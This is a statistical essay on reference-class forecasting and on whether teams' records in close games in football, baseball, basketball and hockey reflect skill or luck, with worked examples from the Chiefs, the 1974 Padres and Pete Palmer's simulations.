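A forecaster who takes the outside view can still pick a reference class that gives the answer they want. A Chiefs fan can choose games with Mahomes at quarterback, while a Denver fan can choose teams that overachieved in close games the year before. Each can then accuse the other of taking the inside view. *Model Combination and Adjustment* calls this "reference class tennis" and quotes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's complaint that everyone who uses the outside view seems to have a different class and a different answer. *Multitudinous outside views* adds that the best class is often obvious only in retrospect, as with forecasts of how well the United States would respond to an epidemic.

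In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts the progress of AI, says he likes reference classes but objects to how broadly people now use the term "outside view". They apply it to extending a trend, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias, or dismissing a claim because it sounds weird. He guesses that only about 20 percent of uses involve a reference class. The other methods then benefit from a good reputation that reference-class forecasting earned and they did not. Kokotajlo recommends dropping the term and naming the actual method.

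One reviewer of the essay replied that misuse is a weak reason to abandon a word, since people misuse "truth" and "entropy" too, and that asking speakers what they mean would be enough. Kokotajlo agreed that this milder proposal was sensible but stood by his own. The disagreement matters little for close-game records, because anyone can look up a definite class such as "teams that won at least 80 percent of their one-score games since 2000." Someone who says "history suggests they'll come back to earth" hasn't specified a class and should have to name one.

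The charge of picking a convenient class is harder to answer. In an interview quoted in Conversable Economist's *Reference class forecasting an origin story from Daniel Kahneman* (2023), Kahneman suggests using several classes. If their statistics roughly agree, the forecast is probably about right, and if they don't, the forecaster needs to think more. The economist Robin Hanson, whom *Model Combination and Adjustment* also quotes, objected to relying too much on unvetted abstractions. By that standard, a class should prove useful on familiar cases before anyone applies it to an unfamiliar one.

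Some evidence also suggests that ordinary forecasters can use the outside view without much harm. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* describes a randomized trial in a large forecasting tournament, in which volunteers who took a one-hour training module were somewhat more accurate. But the module also covered probability and common biases, so the outside view may explain only part of the improvement.

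Unlike most forecasters, sports analysts can test their comparison groups. They can take 20 past seasons, use each candidate group to predict every team's next close-game record, and see which predictions had the smallest errors. They should name the groups before looking at the results, since with enough candidates one will do well by chance. They should also check that the new team differs from the members of the group no more than the members differ from one another. A group of four famous teams with great quarterbacks would meet neither condition.

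### What a good team should expect in close games

The right comparison group also depends on the question. A forecast can use any characteristics that help predict a team's results, but measuring close-game skill requires a group of teams with the same general quality, because close-game skill is defined as what remains after allowing for quality. The group's average record in close games is the record to expect from the team. For a good team, it lies above 50 percent but below the team's overall winning rate.

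Suppose a football team's margins follow a normal distribution with a mean of +5 points and a standard deviation of 13. Zero is 5/13 = 0.385 standard deviations below the mean, so the team wins 65 percent of its games. Its margin falls between 0 and +8 in 24.1 percent of games and between −8 and 0 in 19.2 percent. It therefore wins 24.1 / (24.1 + 19.2), or about 56 percent, of its close games (those decided by 8 points or fewer). It wins 72 percent of games with larger margins.

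| Average margin per game | All games won | Won when the margin is 8 or fewer | Won when the margin is more than 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +2 | 56% | 52% | 59% |
| +5 | 65% | 56% | 72% |
| +10 | 78% | 61% | 87% |

The reason is that a small final margin is itself information about the game. It rules out all the afternoons on which the better team was three touchdowns better, and the games that remain are the ones in which its advantage mostly failed to show. For a team with mean margin μ and standard deviation σ, the share of games decided by exactly m points that it wins is

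1 / (1 + exp(−2μm/σ²))

The share of m-point games that a team wins comes from comparing the height of the bell curve of its margins at +m with the height at −m. If the average margin μ is 5 points and the standard deviation σ is 13, the team wins 51 percent of one-point games, 62 percent of eight-point games and 77 percent of twenty-point games. As m approaches zero, the share approaches one half, however good the team is. These percentages are approximate because opponents vary and football's scoring system makes real margins bunch at 3 and 7.

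Baseball has the same pattern. Tom Ruane, in Baseball Think Factory's *Looking for Clutch Performance in One-Run Games*, grouped the major-league teams of 1901 to 1997 by overall winning percentage and found the median record of each group at each margin:

| Overall winning percentage | 1 run | 2 runs | 3 runs | 4 runs | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below .375 | .400 | .360 | .333 | .316 | .245 |
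| .475 to .525 | .500 | .500 | .500 | .500 | .500 |
| .575 to .625 | .560 | .586 | .593 | .611 | .641 |
| Above .625 | .600 | .621 | .667 | .667 | .733 |

Comparing a team's close games with its other games will therefore make bad teams seem to play better under pressure and good teams seem to play worse. Before Ruane adjusted for team quality, the teams on his list of biggest improvements in one-run games were all bad, and those on his list of biggest declines were all good.

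In 2024 the Chiefs outscored their opponents by 59 points, or 3.5 a game. By the same method, a team with that average should win about 54 percent of its one-score games, or 5.9 of 11, so the Chiefs won about five more than expected. In 2025 they outscored opponents by 2 points a game, which implies 5.2 wins in 10 one-score games, and they won four fewer than expected.

This estimate is slightly circular, because the 11 close wins contributed 50 of the 59 points. Removing those 50 points lowers the expected wins only from 5.9 to 5.6. Leaving out the meaningless 38-0 loss at the end of that season raises them to 6.3. The estimate is fairly robust because the odds in close games stay near even whichever figure one uses for the team's quality.

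### Bill James's formula and the 1974 Padres

Baseball analysts usually measure a team's quality by its runs. The standard tool is the Pythagorean expectation, a formula from the baseball writer Bill James with squares that recall the theorem about triangles:

expected winning percentage = RS² / (RS² + RA²)

Bill James's formula estimates a team's winning percentage as RS²/(RS² + RA²), where RS is runs scored and RA is runs allowed. In an article he wrote in 2002 and later posted on Bill James Online, James looked for a version that would fit one-run games. He began by imagining a league in which every game ends 1-0, so a team's ratio of runs scored to runs allowed equals its ratio of wins to losses. That suggests an exponent of 1 instead of 2. He tested this version on 1,984 team seasons since 1901. It predicted a winning percentage between .540 and .549 for 112 of them, and those teams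 went 2,853-2,385 in one-run games, or .545.

Across all the teams, real records were slightly closer to even than an exponent of 1 implies, and the best fit was

expected one-run winning percentage = RS^0.865 / (RS^0.865 + RA^0.865)

The refinement reduced the total error by only 0.3 percent, so for a quick estimate the plain ratio of runs will do.

The 1974 San Diego Padres scored 541 runs and allowed 830. The ratio 541/830 is 0.652, and raising it to the power 0.865 gives 0.691. Their expected winning percentage in one-run games is therefore 0.691/1.691 = .408, or 19.2 wins in 47 games. The Padres went 31-16 in those games, 11.8 more wins than expected and the largest surplus James found.

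The Padres finished 60-102 overall. Based on their runs scored and allowed, the ordinary Pythagorean formula gives them a .298 record, or 48.3 wins. Subtracting the 19.2 expected one-run wins leaves 29.1 expected wins in the other 115 games, and they won 29. Nearly all of their surplus therefore came in one-run games. This is an extreme case, since James found that 70 to 80 percent of the deviation from Pythagorean records generally occurs in one-run games.

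The Padres' surplus of 11.8 wins is about 3.5 standard deviations above expectation, but they top a list of 1,984 teams. Even if no team had any close-game skill, the luckiest of that many would typically be about 3.4 standard deviations above expectation.

### Why James preferred runs to records

Ruane set his expectations from overall winning percentage. James considered doing the same but decided against it because a team's overall record already includes its one-run games. The 1974 Baltimore Orioles and the 1967 San Francisco Giants, for example, both went 91-71. The Orioles outscored their opponents by only 46 runs and went 40-21 in one-run games and 51-50 in the rest. The Giants outscored theirs by 101 runs and went 28-29 in one-run games and 63-42 in the rest. If one-run records are mostly luck, as Ruane concluded, then the Giants were clearly the better team, but his grouping treats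 the two as equals.

The number of one-run games a team plays in a full season has also varied widely, from 22 to 75. A .600 team that splits 70 one-run games evenly needs a record of about .675 in its other games, while one that splits 30 evenly needs only about .621. No single conversion from overall record to one-run record can therefore suit both teams.

Baseball Prospectus found that teams that win 100 games tend to beat their Pythagorean records, while teams that win 60 tend to fall short. It guessed that good players help in close games. That may be true, but luck would produce some of this correlation anyway, because lucky wins count toward a team's total.

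In practice the two methods often give similar expectations. James's formula gives the 1974 Orioles 31.5 one-run wins, and the median for Ruane's group gives them 32.1. For the Padres the figures are 19.2 and 18.8. The rankings differ more, because Ruane ranked teams by the gap between their one-run record and their record in other games, even after his adjustment. That counts heavily against a team like the 1935 New York Yankees, who went 15-29 in one-run games and 74-31 in the rest. They are the worst team on his adjusted list and the eighth worst on James's. (James wrote that their lists of the five worst had no team in common, but the 1966 Yankees, at 15-38, are on both.)

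A poor choice of comparison can also damage a manager's reputation. James's article grew out of a discussion in which a friend remarked on Bobby Cox's relatively poor record in one-run games with the Atlanta Braves. From 1990 to 2001 the Braves scored 8,836 runs and allowed 7,409, which by the ordinary Pythagorean formula should produce a .587 record. Their record in one-run games was 297-256, or .537, which looks weak next to .587. But compared with what teams of that quality normally do in one-run games, the Braves were about two wins short over the whole period.

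## Whether close-game success carries over to the next season

If some teams are skilled at winning close games, they should tend to beat their expected close-game records year after year. Analysts have tested this in football, baseball, basketball and hockey by comparing how far each team finished above or below expectation in one season with the same figure for the next season. Almost every correlation they found is 0.1 or lower.

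### The NFL since 1990

Chase Stuart, in Football Perspective's *Is Winning In Close Games Sustainable?*, used every NFL team since 1990 and counted a game as close if the margin was seven points or fewer. He calculated each team's expected close-game record from its record in other games. A team plays only eight or nine of those other games in a season, so he first added 11 imaginary games, split evenly between wins and losses, which pulls the estimate toward .500.

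The 2012 Indianapolis Colts won nine of their ten close games but went 2-4 in the others. Stuart added 5.5 wins and 5.5 losses to that 2-4 record, which makes 7.5 wins in 17 games, or .441. He therefore expected the Colts to win 4.4 of their close games. Their surplus of 4.6 wins is the largest in his data, and it fell to 1.7 the next year.

Across the league, the correlation between a team's surplus in one season and its surplus in the next was 0.04. With about 860 pairs of seasons, chance alone typically produces a correlation of about 0.03 in either direction, so 0.04 is hard to tell from zero.

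The year-to-year correlation may even be slightly too high, because Stuart's benchmark is probably too high for strong teams. A team that won all ten of its other games would get an expected close-game percentage of 15.5/21, or .738. Under the bell-curve model of margins, even a team ten points better than its average opponent wins only about 61 percent of its close games. Strong teams will therefore tend to fall short of the benchmark, and weak teams will tend to beat it. Since strong teams often stay strong, some will fall short two years in a row, which creates a small positive correlation without any close-game skill.

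Sixteen teams in Stuart's table won at least three more close games than expected, and ten of them had losing records in their other games. The 16 averaged 3.5 extra close wins. The next year they averaged 0.55, with 11 above expectation and five below. The league-wide correlation of 0.04 implies an average of only about 0.14. But chance typically moves the average of 16 teams by about a third of a win, so the difference is weak evidence that their success carried over.

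The Carolina Panthers are a good example because they had the same coach, Ron Rivera, and the same main quarterback, Cam Newton, from 2011 to 2018. Their close-game records in those eight seasons were 1-5, 1-7, 5-2, 4-2-1, 6-1, 2-6, 7-1 and 2-7, for a total of 28-31-1. Judged on one season alone, they would have looked good at winning close games in 2015 and bad at it in 2016.

### Counting teams whose overall record fell

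Phil Steele's counts for college football look more dramatic. Over 25 years, 711 teams in the top division had at least two more close wins than close losses, and 74.5 percent of them had the same or a worse record the next season. Of the 147 teams with at least four more close wins than close losses, 126 (86 percent) had the same or a worse record. Of the 682 teams with at least two more close losses than close wins, 75.3 percent had the same or a better record the next year.

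These figures are for overall records, not records in close games. Teams with many close wins usually have good overall records, and good records tend to get worse the next season anyway. Suppose overall records in successive seasons had a correlation of 0.32, the figure Gary Smith found between the two parts of an NFL season. A team one standard deviation above average would then have about a 76 percent chance of doing worse the next year, however it won its games. College records are probably more stable than that, so close-game luck may well explain part of Steele's result. To show how much, he would need to compare these teams with others that had the same overall record but fewer close wins.

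Steele's NFL counts have the same limitation. Of 106 teams with at least three net close wins, 73 had a worse record the following year, 14 had a better one and 19 had the same. He counts an unchanged record as a success for his rule, which raises the success rate from 69 to 87 percent. The counts can still be useful for betting on how many games a team will win, as Steele intends.

In Steele's table of every NFL team's close games in 2025, the five teams that Sports Illustrated listed as the best in one-score games in 2024 won 18 and lost 23. This is a direct but very small test of persistence, and five average teams could easily have the same record by luck.

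### A century of one-run games

Baseball is a less noisy test than football because each team plays more than 40 one-run games a season. Tom Ruane's study at Baseball Think Factory covers 1,838 pairs of successive seasons between 1901 and 1997. He calculated an adjusted gap between each team's record in one-run games and its record in other games, then measured how much that gap changed from year to year. The Atlanta Braves' gap was −.041 in 1968, +.095 in 1969 and −.045 in 1970, so it changed by about .14 each year.

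Ruane then estimated how large a change to expect from chance alone by pairing each team with another team and year picked at random and repeating the calculation.

| Average difference between the two seasons | Same team, next year | Random pair |
|---|---|---|
| Overall winning percentage | .0594 | .0952 |
| Adjusted one-run gap | .1003 | .1034 |

Two overall records are much closer when they belong to the same team in successive years. Records in one-run games are hardly any closer, and Ruane concluded that one year's close-game record was "absolutely no use" for predicting the next. Bob Boynton had reached the same conclusion by a different method in the 1997 *Baseball Research Journal*.

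Ruane didn't calculate correlations, but his averages imply them. If the measurements follow a bell curve, the average difference between two of them is proportional to the square root of 1 − r, where r is their correlation. The correlation is then 1 minus the square of the ratio between the two columns:

overall record: 1 − (.0594/.0952)² = 0.61

adjusted one-run gap: 1 − (.1003/.1034)² = 0.06

The second figure has a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 0.05, so it is consistent with a true correlation of either zero or 0.1. Ruane's measure also makes any skill somewhat harder to detect, because subtracting the record in other games adds the luck from those games.

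Rob Mains of Baseball Prospectus used a simpler method in 2016. He correlated teams' one-run winning percentages in successive seasons from 1969 to 2015, without comparing them with an expected record, and got 0.05. He also found a correlation of 0.28 between teams' one-run records and their records in other games, which suggests that general quality accounts for roughly a tenth of the variance in one-run records. Because most of a team's quality lasts into the next year, quality alone should produce a season-to-season correlation of 0.05 or a little more, so close-game skill isn't needed to explain the result.

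The teams with the best and worst records in one-run games in Mains's data look ordinary in the seasons before and after. The 2012 Baltimore Orioles had the best record of the period, 29-9. They were 22-22 the year before and 20-31 the year after. The 1999 Kansas City Royals had the worst record, 11-32. They were 17-16 the year before and 21-26 the year after.

### Do losing teams keep losing?

Bill James reached a slightly different conclusion from Ruane's. His study at Bill James Online covered 1,984 team seasons, and he looked at how teams did a year after winning at least five more or five fewer one-run games than his formula predicted.

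| Group | Teams | One-run wins against expectation | The same teams the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five or more wins above | 140 | +897.7 | −23.6 |
| Five or more wins below | 153 | −990.6 | −93.9 |

The best teams kept none of their surplus, while the worst kept about 9 percent of their deficit, or 0.6 of a win per team. James inferred that a team can't consistently win more than its share of one-run games but might consistently lose more than its share. He acknowledged that the result could be a hiccup in the data, but thought it "a pretty healthy hiccup".

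Whether the deficit is large enough to be meaningful depends on how large a deficit luck could produce. About 31 percent of games in James's data were decided by one run, or about 48 per team each season. If each is close to a coin flip, the standard deviation of one team's wins is sqrt(48 × 0.25), or about 3.5. The standard deviation of a group's total wins grows with the square root of the number of teams, so it is about 41 wins for the 140 best teams and 43 for the 153 worst. The best teams' deficit of 23.6 wins is therefore about half a standard deviation from zero, and the worst teams' deficit of 93.9 wins is a little over two.

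Chance alone produces a deviation that large, in either direction, about 3 percent of the time. But James looked at two groups and would have found such a result interesting in either, so the chance of seeing at least one was nearer 6 percent. The difference between the groups is also weak evidence. Persistence was about −3 percent for the best teams and 9 percent for the worst, a gap of 1.9 standard errors, and nothing in James's reasoning implied that losers would differ from winners. If the true rate is the same for both groups, the best estimate from his data is about 4 percent, give or take 3.

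James's estimate was less precise than it could have been because he looked only at the teams at the extremes. He argued that the teams in the middle were mostly uninformative, and it's true that one team finishing a win above expectation is very weak evidence about persistence. But there are so many middling teams that together they provide nearly half of the information about a straight-line relationship between one season and the next.

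### Same players, fewer games

A reader of Mains's 2016 article reasonably objected that relief pitchers wear out or leave quickly, so a team whose skill depended on them might lose it by the next season. The correlation between seasons would then be low even if skill partly explained the one-run records. The reader suggested looking at organizations over three to five years. Mains replied with the example of the Orioles, whose manager, Buck Showalter, had a reputation for handling relievers well. Their relievers had been fairly consistent at stopping runners already on base from scoring, but their one-run record had been "all over the map".

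Another way around the problem is to compare the two halves of one season, when a team has mostly the same players, but each half includes few one-run games. *One-run games and in-season variance* (Mains, 2019) gives the best one-run record in the majors after 81 games as the New York Yankees' 13-5, and the worst as Kansas City's 5-16. Over 20 games, luck alone produces a standard deviation of 11 percentage points in winning percentage, so even a team with no special weakness will sometimes start as badly as Kansas City did.

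Russell Carleton of Baseball Prospectus grouped each franchise's games from 1993 to 2011 into blocks of four or five years and estimated how repeatable its record in one-run games was. The reliability was 0.17 at 40 one-run games, which is about a season's worth. At 20 games it would be about 0.09, so a team's one-run records in the two halves of a season should have a correlation of only about 0.09, even if the roster stayed the same. Some of that correlation would come from the team's general quality, which Carleton did not subtract.

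One of Carleton's readers pointed out that teams change a good deal over his five-year blocks, which would lower his figure. A within-season test keeps the roster fixed but loses half the games, and it isn't obvious that this is better.

### Basketball and hockey

In *Are These Four Contenders Too Good to Be True?* (The Ringer, 2020), Zach Kram looked at National Basketball Association (NBA) games decided by three points or fewer. Since the league adopted the three-point shot in 1979, the correlation between teams' records in these games from one season to the next has been 0.1. The 32 teams that won 20 percent or less of their close games in a season went a combined 43-254 in them, then 177-207 (.461) the next season.

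They probably fell short of .500 because most teams with such records are below average overall. Even for average teams, finishing 15 wins short of an even split over 384 games is a gap of only 1.5 standard errors. The Dallas Mavericks, whose 2-11 record in close games in 2019-20 prompted the article, were an exception because they were a good team. They had gone 7-7 in close games the year before.

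Hockey is perhaps a better place than baseball to look for close-game skill. Arctic Ice Hockey (2009) points out that a hockey team can protect a lead by giving up attack for defense. A baseball team can't, because it already concentrates entirely on defense when the opponent is batting. A single goal is also worth more than a single run, and in the low-scoring 2003-04 season, almost half of National Hockey League (NHL) games were decided by one goal.

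From 1979-80 to 2003-04, the r-squared between NHL teams' one-goal records in successive seasons was 0.05, which means the correlation was about 0.22. Mains's 0.05 for baseball is itself a correlation, so the two figures are not directly comparable. Pension Plan Puppets' *Repeatability of One-Goal Victories*, which covers the three seasons from 2009-10 to 2011-12, also reports a correlation rather than an r-squared.

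| Correlation between successive seasons | Close games | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Baseball, 1901 to 1997 | 0.06 | 0.61 (all games) |
| NHL, 1979-80 to 2003-04 | 0.22 | 0.61 (all games) |
| NHL, 2009-10 to 2011-12 | 0.08 | 0.55 (wins by two or more goals) |

The correlation of 0.22 is the highest team figure in any of these sports, but both hockey studies used raw results, so it partly reflects general team quality. The league had very strong and very weak teams in the 1980s, which could plausibly account for the whole correlation. The later study has only about 60 pairs of seasons and a standard error of 0.13, so the two hockey results don't contradict each other. Sample size also explains part of the difference between the columns, since a team plays fewer close games than games overall.

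The results for individual players are very different. The Math Checks Out's *Is Clutch Performance Predictable?* measured how much NBA players contributed to their teams' chances of winning during the last five minutes of close games. Across 3,244 pairs of seasons, the r-squared between the two seasons was 0.26, a correlation of about 0.5. But a player's total depends on how good he is in general and how often his team gives him the ball late in the game, so stars would rank near the top every year even if none of them played better under pressure.

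### What close-game winners have in common

If winning close games is a skill, teams that do it well should share some visible trait that explains their success. James compared the 50 major-league teams since 1950 that did best in one-run games, relative to expectation, with the 50 that did worst.

| Season average | 50 best | 50 worst |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen bases | 96 | 92 |
| Sacrifice bunts | 71 | 67 |
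| Home runs | 117 | 127 |
| Runs scored | 658 | 674 |
| Walks issued by pitchers | 513 | 531 |
| Earned runs allowed per nine innings | 3.77 | 3.91 |
| Saves | 34 | 30 |

As a traditional manager would predict, the best teams bunted and stole a little more, relied less on home runs and had better pitching. But four extra stolen bases over six months can't explain much, and James said that anyone trying to predict one-run records from these traits would fail. The extra saves may also result from close wins rather than causing them. A relief pitcher usually earns a save by finishing a narrow win, so a team that wins more one-run games will collect more saves for that reason alone.

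Most people who believe in close-game skill in baseball credit the bullpen, the group of relief pitchers who take over from the starter. Baseball Prospectus' *Bullpens the Last Word* tests this using the seasons from 1980 to 1998, except for two strike-shortened ones. It ranks bullpens by how well opponents hit against them in the late innings of close games. The three best and three worst in each league each year form two groups of 102 teams each.

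The teams with the best bullpens won 0.22 more one-run games than their overall records predicted, and those with the worst won 0.26 fewer. The gap was about half a win a season, with a standard error of about half a win. Bullpens made a bigger difference to total wins. The best group beat its Pythagorean record by 1.3 wins, and the worst fell short by 1.6. Good and bad starting rotations showed no such gap, so the effect seems to come from the relievers.

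A good bullpen raises a team's overall record and therefore its expected record in one-run games, so the study misses some of the benefit. But the study also picked bullpens that had pitched well in close games that same season. Some were just lucky, and that luck helped win those games, which exaggerates the benefit. A forecast would have to rank bullpens on the previous year's pitching, which would probably shrink the gap. Ruane noted that the 1997 Seattle Mariners had a historically bad bullpen and still won .543 of their one-run games, against .560 of their other games. Baltimore had an excellent bullpen that year but a larger drop, winning .625 of its other games and .560 of its one-run games.

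FanGraphs' *How Much Luck Is Involved in One-Run Games?* models teams' one-run records from 2007 to 2011 using the strikeouts, walks, power, fielding and baserunning of their hitters, starters and relievers, along with the effect of their ballpark. Only the relievers' strikeout and walk rates and the hitters' power were statistically significant. Fielding and baserunning had almost no effect, and the model explained little of the variation in teams' records.

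The finding about relievers fits the bullpen theory. The finding about power seems to contradict James, whose worst teams hit more home runs, but both may be right. FanGraphs modeled teams' records in one-run games, and power helps a team win games of every kind. James adjusted for the runs a team scored, so power would matter in his comparison only if it helped more in close games than in others.

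The FanGraphs model projected a .647 record in one-run games for the 2012 Orioles, who actually finished at .763. By this estimate, identifiable strengths account for between five and six of the ten wins by which they beat an even split, and about four are unexplained. That is a generous allowance for skill. In Ruane's data, even teams that won more than 62.5 percent of all their games had a median of .600 in one-run games, and the Orioles were not nearly that good. They scored 712 runs and allowed 705 (Mains 2019, *Is a team's record in one-run games and blowouts indicative of quality?*), and James's formula projects .502 from those totals. With many candidate measures and only 150 team seasons, a model can easily fit some luck as if it were a pattern. The Orioles' 20-31 record in one-run games in 2013 fits James's projection much better, though it doesn't settle which projection was better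 because the team had changed somewhat.

### Managers and other possible exceptions

A low correlation across a league doesn't rule out a few real exceptions. Baseball Prospectus' *Divide and Conquer, NL West* proposes the manager Bruce Bochy as one. From 1995 to 1999, Bochy's San Diego teams went 132-109 in one-run games (.548) and 277-274 in the rest. At their winning rate in the other games, they would have won about 121 of the one-run games, so they were 11 wins ahead over five years. That surplus is about 1.4 standard errors, and roughly one average manager in 12 would have one at least that large by chance.

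James's article began with Tony Muser of the Royals, a manager with a poor record in one-run games. Muser's teams won 2.1 more of these games than expected in 1998, then 9.8, 1.9 and 5.3 fewer in the next three seasons. The total, about 15 wins below expectation, is a little over two standard errors, and James said it could certainly be coincidence. The worst record he found belonged to Bill Dahlen, who managed Brooklyn from 1910 to 1913 and finished 21 wins below expectation. That is about three standard errors, but the unluckiest of several hundred managers would probably be about that far below.

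Luck is a less convincing explanation for the Minnesota Timberwolves' record. Over the decade before Kram's 2020 article in The Ringer, they won 39 fewer games than their points scored and allowed predicted, more than three times the shortfall of any other NBA team. If luck is worth about three wins in a typical season, it should come to nine or ten over a decade, since good and bad seasons partly cancel out, and 39 is a lot even for the unluckiest of 30 teams. The article offers no serious explanation. However, the shortfall covers all of their games, so some of it may not come from close ones.

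## How much of the spread between teams is luck

Comparing one season with the next can't separate luck from real changes in the teams. Another method needs only one season's final standings. It treats the variance in teams' winning percentages as the sum of the variance from skill and the variance from luck, Var(X) = Var(S) + Var(L). The total variance can be calculated from the standings, and the variance from luck is 0.25/n for n even games. Subtracting the variance from luck from the total gives the variance from skill.

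### The 2025 NFL season, step by step

Each of the 32 teams played 17 games in 2025, so the average was 8.5 wins, counting the one tie as half a win for each side. Denver, New England and Seattle each won 14 games, while the Jets, Titans, Raiders and Cardinals each won three.

The observed variance is the average squared difference between each team's wins and the mean of 8.5. Denver contributes 5.5² = 30.25, and the Chiefs, with six wins, contribute 2.5² = 6.25. The 32 squares add up to 371.5, and dividing by 32 gives 11.6. If every game were a coin flip, the variance would be 17 × 0.25 = 4.25.

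| 2025 NFL season | Variance of wins | Standard deviation in wins | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 11.6 | 3.4 | 100% |
| Luck | 4.25 | 2.1 | 37% |
| Skill (the remainder) | 7.4 | 2.7 | 63% |

Only the variances of luck and skill add up to the observed variance. Their standard deviations sum to 4.8 wins, well above the observed 3.4, because luck often helps bad teams and hurts good ones. As a winning percentage, the standard deviation of skill is 2.7/17, or about 0.16.

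Luck alone can't explain the spread in the standings. If every game were a coin flip, a team would have a 0.6 percent chance of winning 14 or more of its 17 games, and the same chance of winning three or fewer. In a league of 32 such teams, an average of 0.4 teams per season would finish with one of those records, but seven did in the 2025 season.

The figure of 4.25 is slightly too high, because a team with an 80 percent chance of winning has less variable results than one with a 50 percent chance. Correcting for this raises the standard deviation of skill only from 0.160 to 0.165. The small number of teams is a bigger problem, because a variance calculated from 32 teams is typically off by about a quarter. Luck's share in a season like this one could plausibly be between 30 and 50 percent.

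Aoki, Assunção and Vaz de Melo (2017), in *Luck is Hard to Beat*, use the skill share as a test of whether a league differs from a random one. They simulate many seasons with equal teams, keeping the real schedule and home advantage, and see how large a share arises by chance. For 32 coin-flip teams, the middle 95 percent of results run from about −0.8 to 0.35, so the NFL's 0.63 is clearly too large for luck alone. (The share is negative when teams finish closer together than coin flips would put them.)

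The test covered 1,503 seasons of basketball, soccer, volleyball and handball. Most handball leagues were indistinguishable from random ones. In Spain's top soccer league, removing three of the 20 teams was enough to make the rest look random. But removing the teams farthest from the average necessarily shrinks the spread, and a test with fewer teams and games is more likely to miss real differences. The other 17 Spanish teams were probably closer in skill than the full league, but not necessarily equal.

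### How many games it takes for skill to match luck

Luck's share depends on the length of the season. To describe a sport without reference to season length, we can ask how many games it takes for skill and luck to contribute equally to the variance. The variance of luck over n games is p(1 − p)/n. Setting it equal to the variance of skill and solving for n gives

K = p(1 − p) / Var(S)

Substituting K into the formula for reliability gives

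R = Var(S) / (Var(S) + p(1 − p)/n) = n / (n + K)

so luck's share of the variance is K/(n + K). K is also the number of average games to add to a team's record when estimating its skill, which is why it goes by the name of added average games.

For the 2025 NFL season, K is 0.25/0.0255, or about 10 games. The uncertainty in one season's variance makes anything from 7 to 16 plausible. Chase Stuart added 11 evenly split games to each NFL team's record in his study of close games, and the formula shows what that number implies about skill:

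standard deviation of skill = sqrt(0.25/11) = 0.15

About two-thirds of NFL teams would win between 35 and 65 percent of their games in the long run. Skill begins to explain more of the spread between teams' records than luck does about two-thirds of the way through a season.

Close-game skill must vary much less than this because it excludes general quality. If its standard deviation is 0.05, then K = 0.25/0.0025 = 100 close games, or about 12 seasons at eight close games a year. If it is 0.03, then K = 0.25/0.0009 = 278 close games, or about 35 seasons. K rises steeply as the spread in skill shrinks because it is inversely proportional to the square of that spread.

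| Standard deviation of skill | K | Luck's share over 8 games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (all NFL games) | 11 | 58% |
| 0.05 | 100 | 93% |
| 0.03 | 278 | 97% |

The persistence studies give a rough idea of the real K. If skill never changed, Stuart's season-to-season correlation of 0.04 would imply a K of about 190 close games, but that correlation is hard to distinguish from zero, and a correlation of zero would make K infinite. In baseball, Russell Carleton's reliability of 0.17 over 40 one-run games implies a K of 40 × 0.83/0.17 = 195. Carleton didn't subtract teams' general quality, so K for close-game skill alone must be larger.

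### A thousand seasons of coin flips

In *Calculating Skill and Luck in Major League Baseball* (2017), the baseball statistician Pete Palmer checked the luck part of the spread by simulating 1,000 seasons of the real 162-game schedule, with every game decided by a coin flip. The standard deviation averaged 6.35 wins, almost exactly the 6.36 that the formula gives. With that spread, the best of 30 identical teams would typically win about 94 games and the worst about 68, which is similar to many real pennant races.

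Real standings are more spread out than luck alone would produce. From 2011 to 2016 the standard deviation was 10.95 wins, and removing the variance due to luck leaves a standard deviation of 8.9 wins for skill. Palmer rounds this recent skill figure to 9 wins, or 0.055 in winning percentage, and finds that skill and luck contribute equally to the spread after 81 games, half a season. That number of games is K for baseball.

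Palmer also describes skill and luck as nearly equal over a full season, which is only loosely true. Their standard deviations look similar, at 9 wins for skill and 6.36 for luck, but the variances are 81 and 40.5, so luck accounts for a third of the total variance.

In a second simulation, Palmer gave the teams different abilities, with a standard deviation of 9 wins. Teams that won 89 to 91 games had an average ability of 86.5 wins, and about 70 percent of them had been lucky. Teams that won 59 to 61 games had an average ability of about 67 wins. Palmer then found that the 177 real teams since 1901 that won 89 to 91 games averaged 86.6 wins the next year, almost exactly the simulated ability. He concluded that regression to the mean is "simply due to luck."

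The match is partly a coincidence. Skill varied more in the early decades, with a standard deviation of 15 wins in 1901–10 and around 13 until 1950. Pooling all of Palmer's decades since 1901 gives a standard deviation of about 11 wins and a reliability of about 0.76, so luck alone should pull a 90-win team back only to about 88. Real changes in the teams probably caused the rest of the drop, which is more than a win. Tom Ruane's figures support this, because they imply a correlation of 0.61 between one year's overall record and the next, lower than the 0.76 expected if only luck changed.

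Because of luck, the most skilled team often doesn't finish first. When Palmer simulated one 30-team league with no playoffs, the best team finished first in 40 percent of seasons. When he simulated two leagues with three divisions each and eight playoff teams, the best team reached the playoffs 86 percent of the time but won the championship only 22 percent of the time. *Randomness in Competitions* (2012) uses a simpler model, with one upset probability per league, and estimates the chance that the best team has the best record at 31 percent in baseball, 30 percent in the NFL, 32 percent in the NHL and 45 percent in the NBA.

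### Comparing leagues of different lengths

Palmer made the same calculation for football and basketball. In the NFL from 2010 to 2015, the standard deviation of team wins was 3.07 overall and 2.00 from luck, which leaves 2.33 for skill, or 0.146 in winning percentage. In the NBA from 2010 to 2016, skill had a standard deviation of 0.148. The two leagues therefore have almost the same K, about 12 games for football and 11 for basketball. But luck made up 42 percent of the variance in football records and only 13 percent in basketball, because an NBA team normally plays 82 games and an NFL team then played 16.

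Baseball has a K of about 83 by the same method, so we learn far less about the teams from one baseball game than from one football game. But the baseball season is long enough that luck was 34 percent of the variance in records, less than in football.

The Noll-Scully ratio, a common measure of competitive balance, divides the observed standard deviation of teams' wins by the standard deviation that luck alone would produce. It is about sqrt(1 + n/K), so it grows with the number of games, n, even if the teams stay the same. Palmer's figures give 1.5 for the NFL and 1.7 for baseball, which makes football look more balanced. But if NFL teams with the same skills played 162 games, as baseball teams do, their ratio would be about 3.8. Lopez, Matthews and Baumer (2017) make the same criticism in *How often does the best team win?* and conclude that baseball is the more balanced sport.

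### Schedules, injuries and matchups

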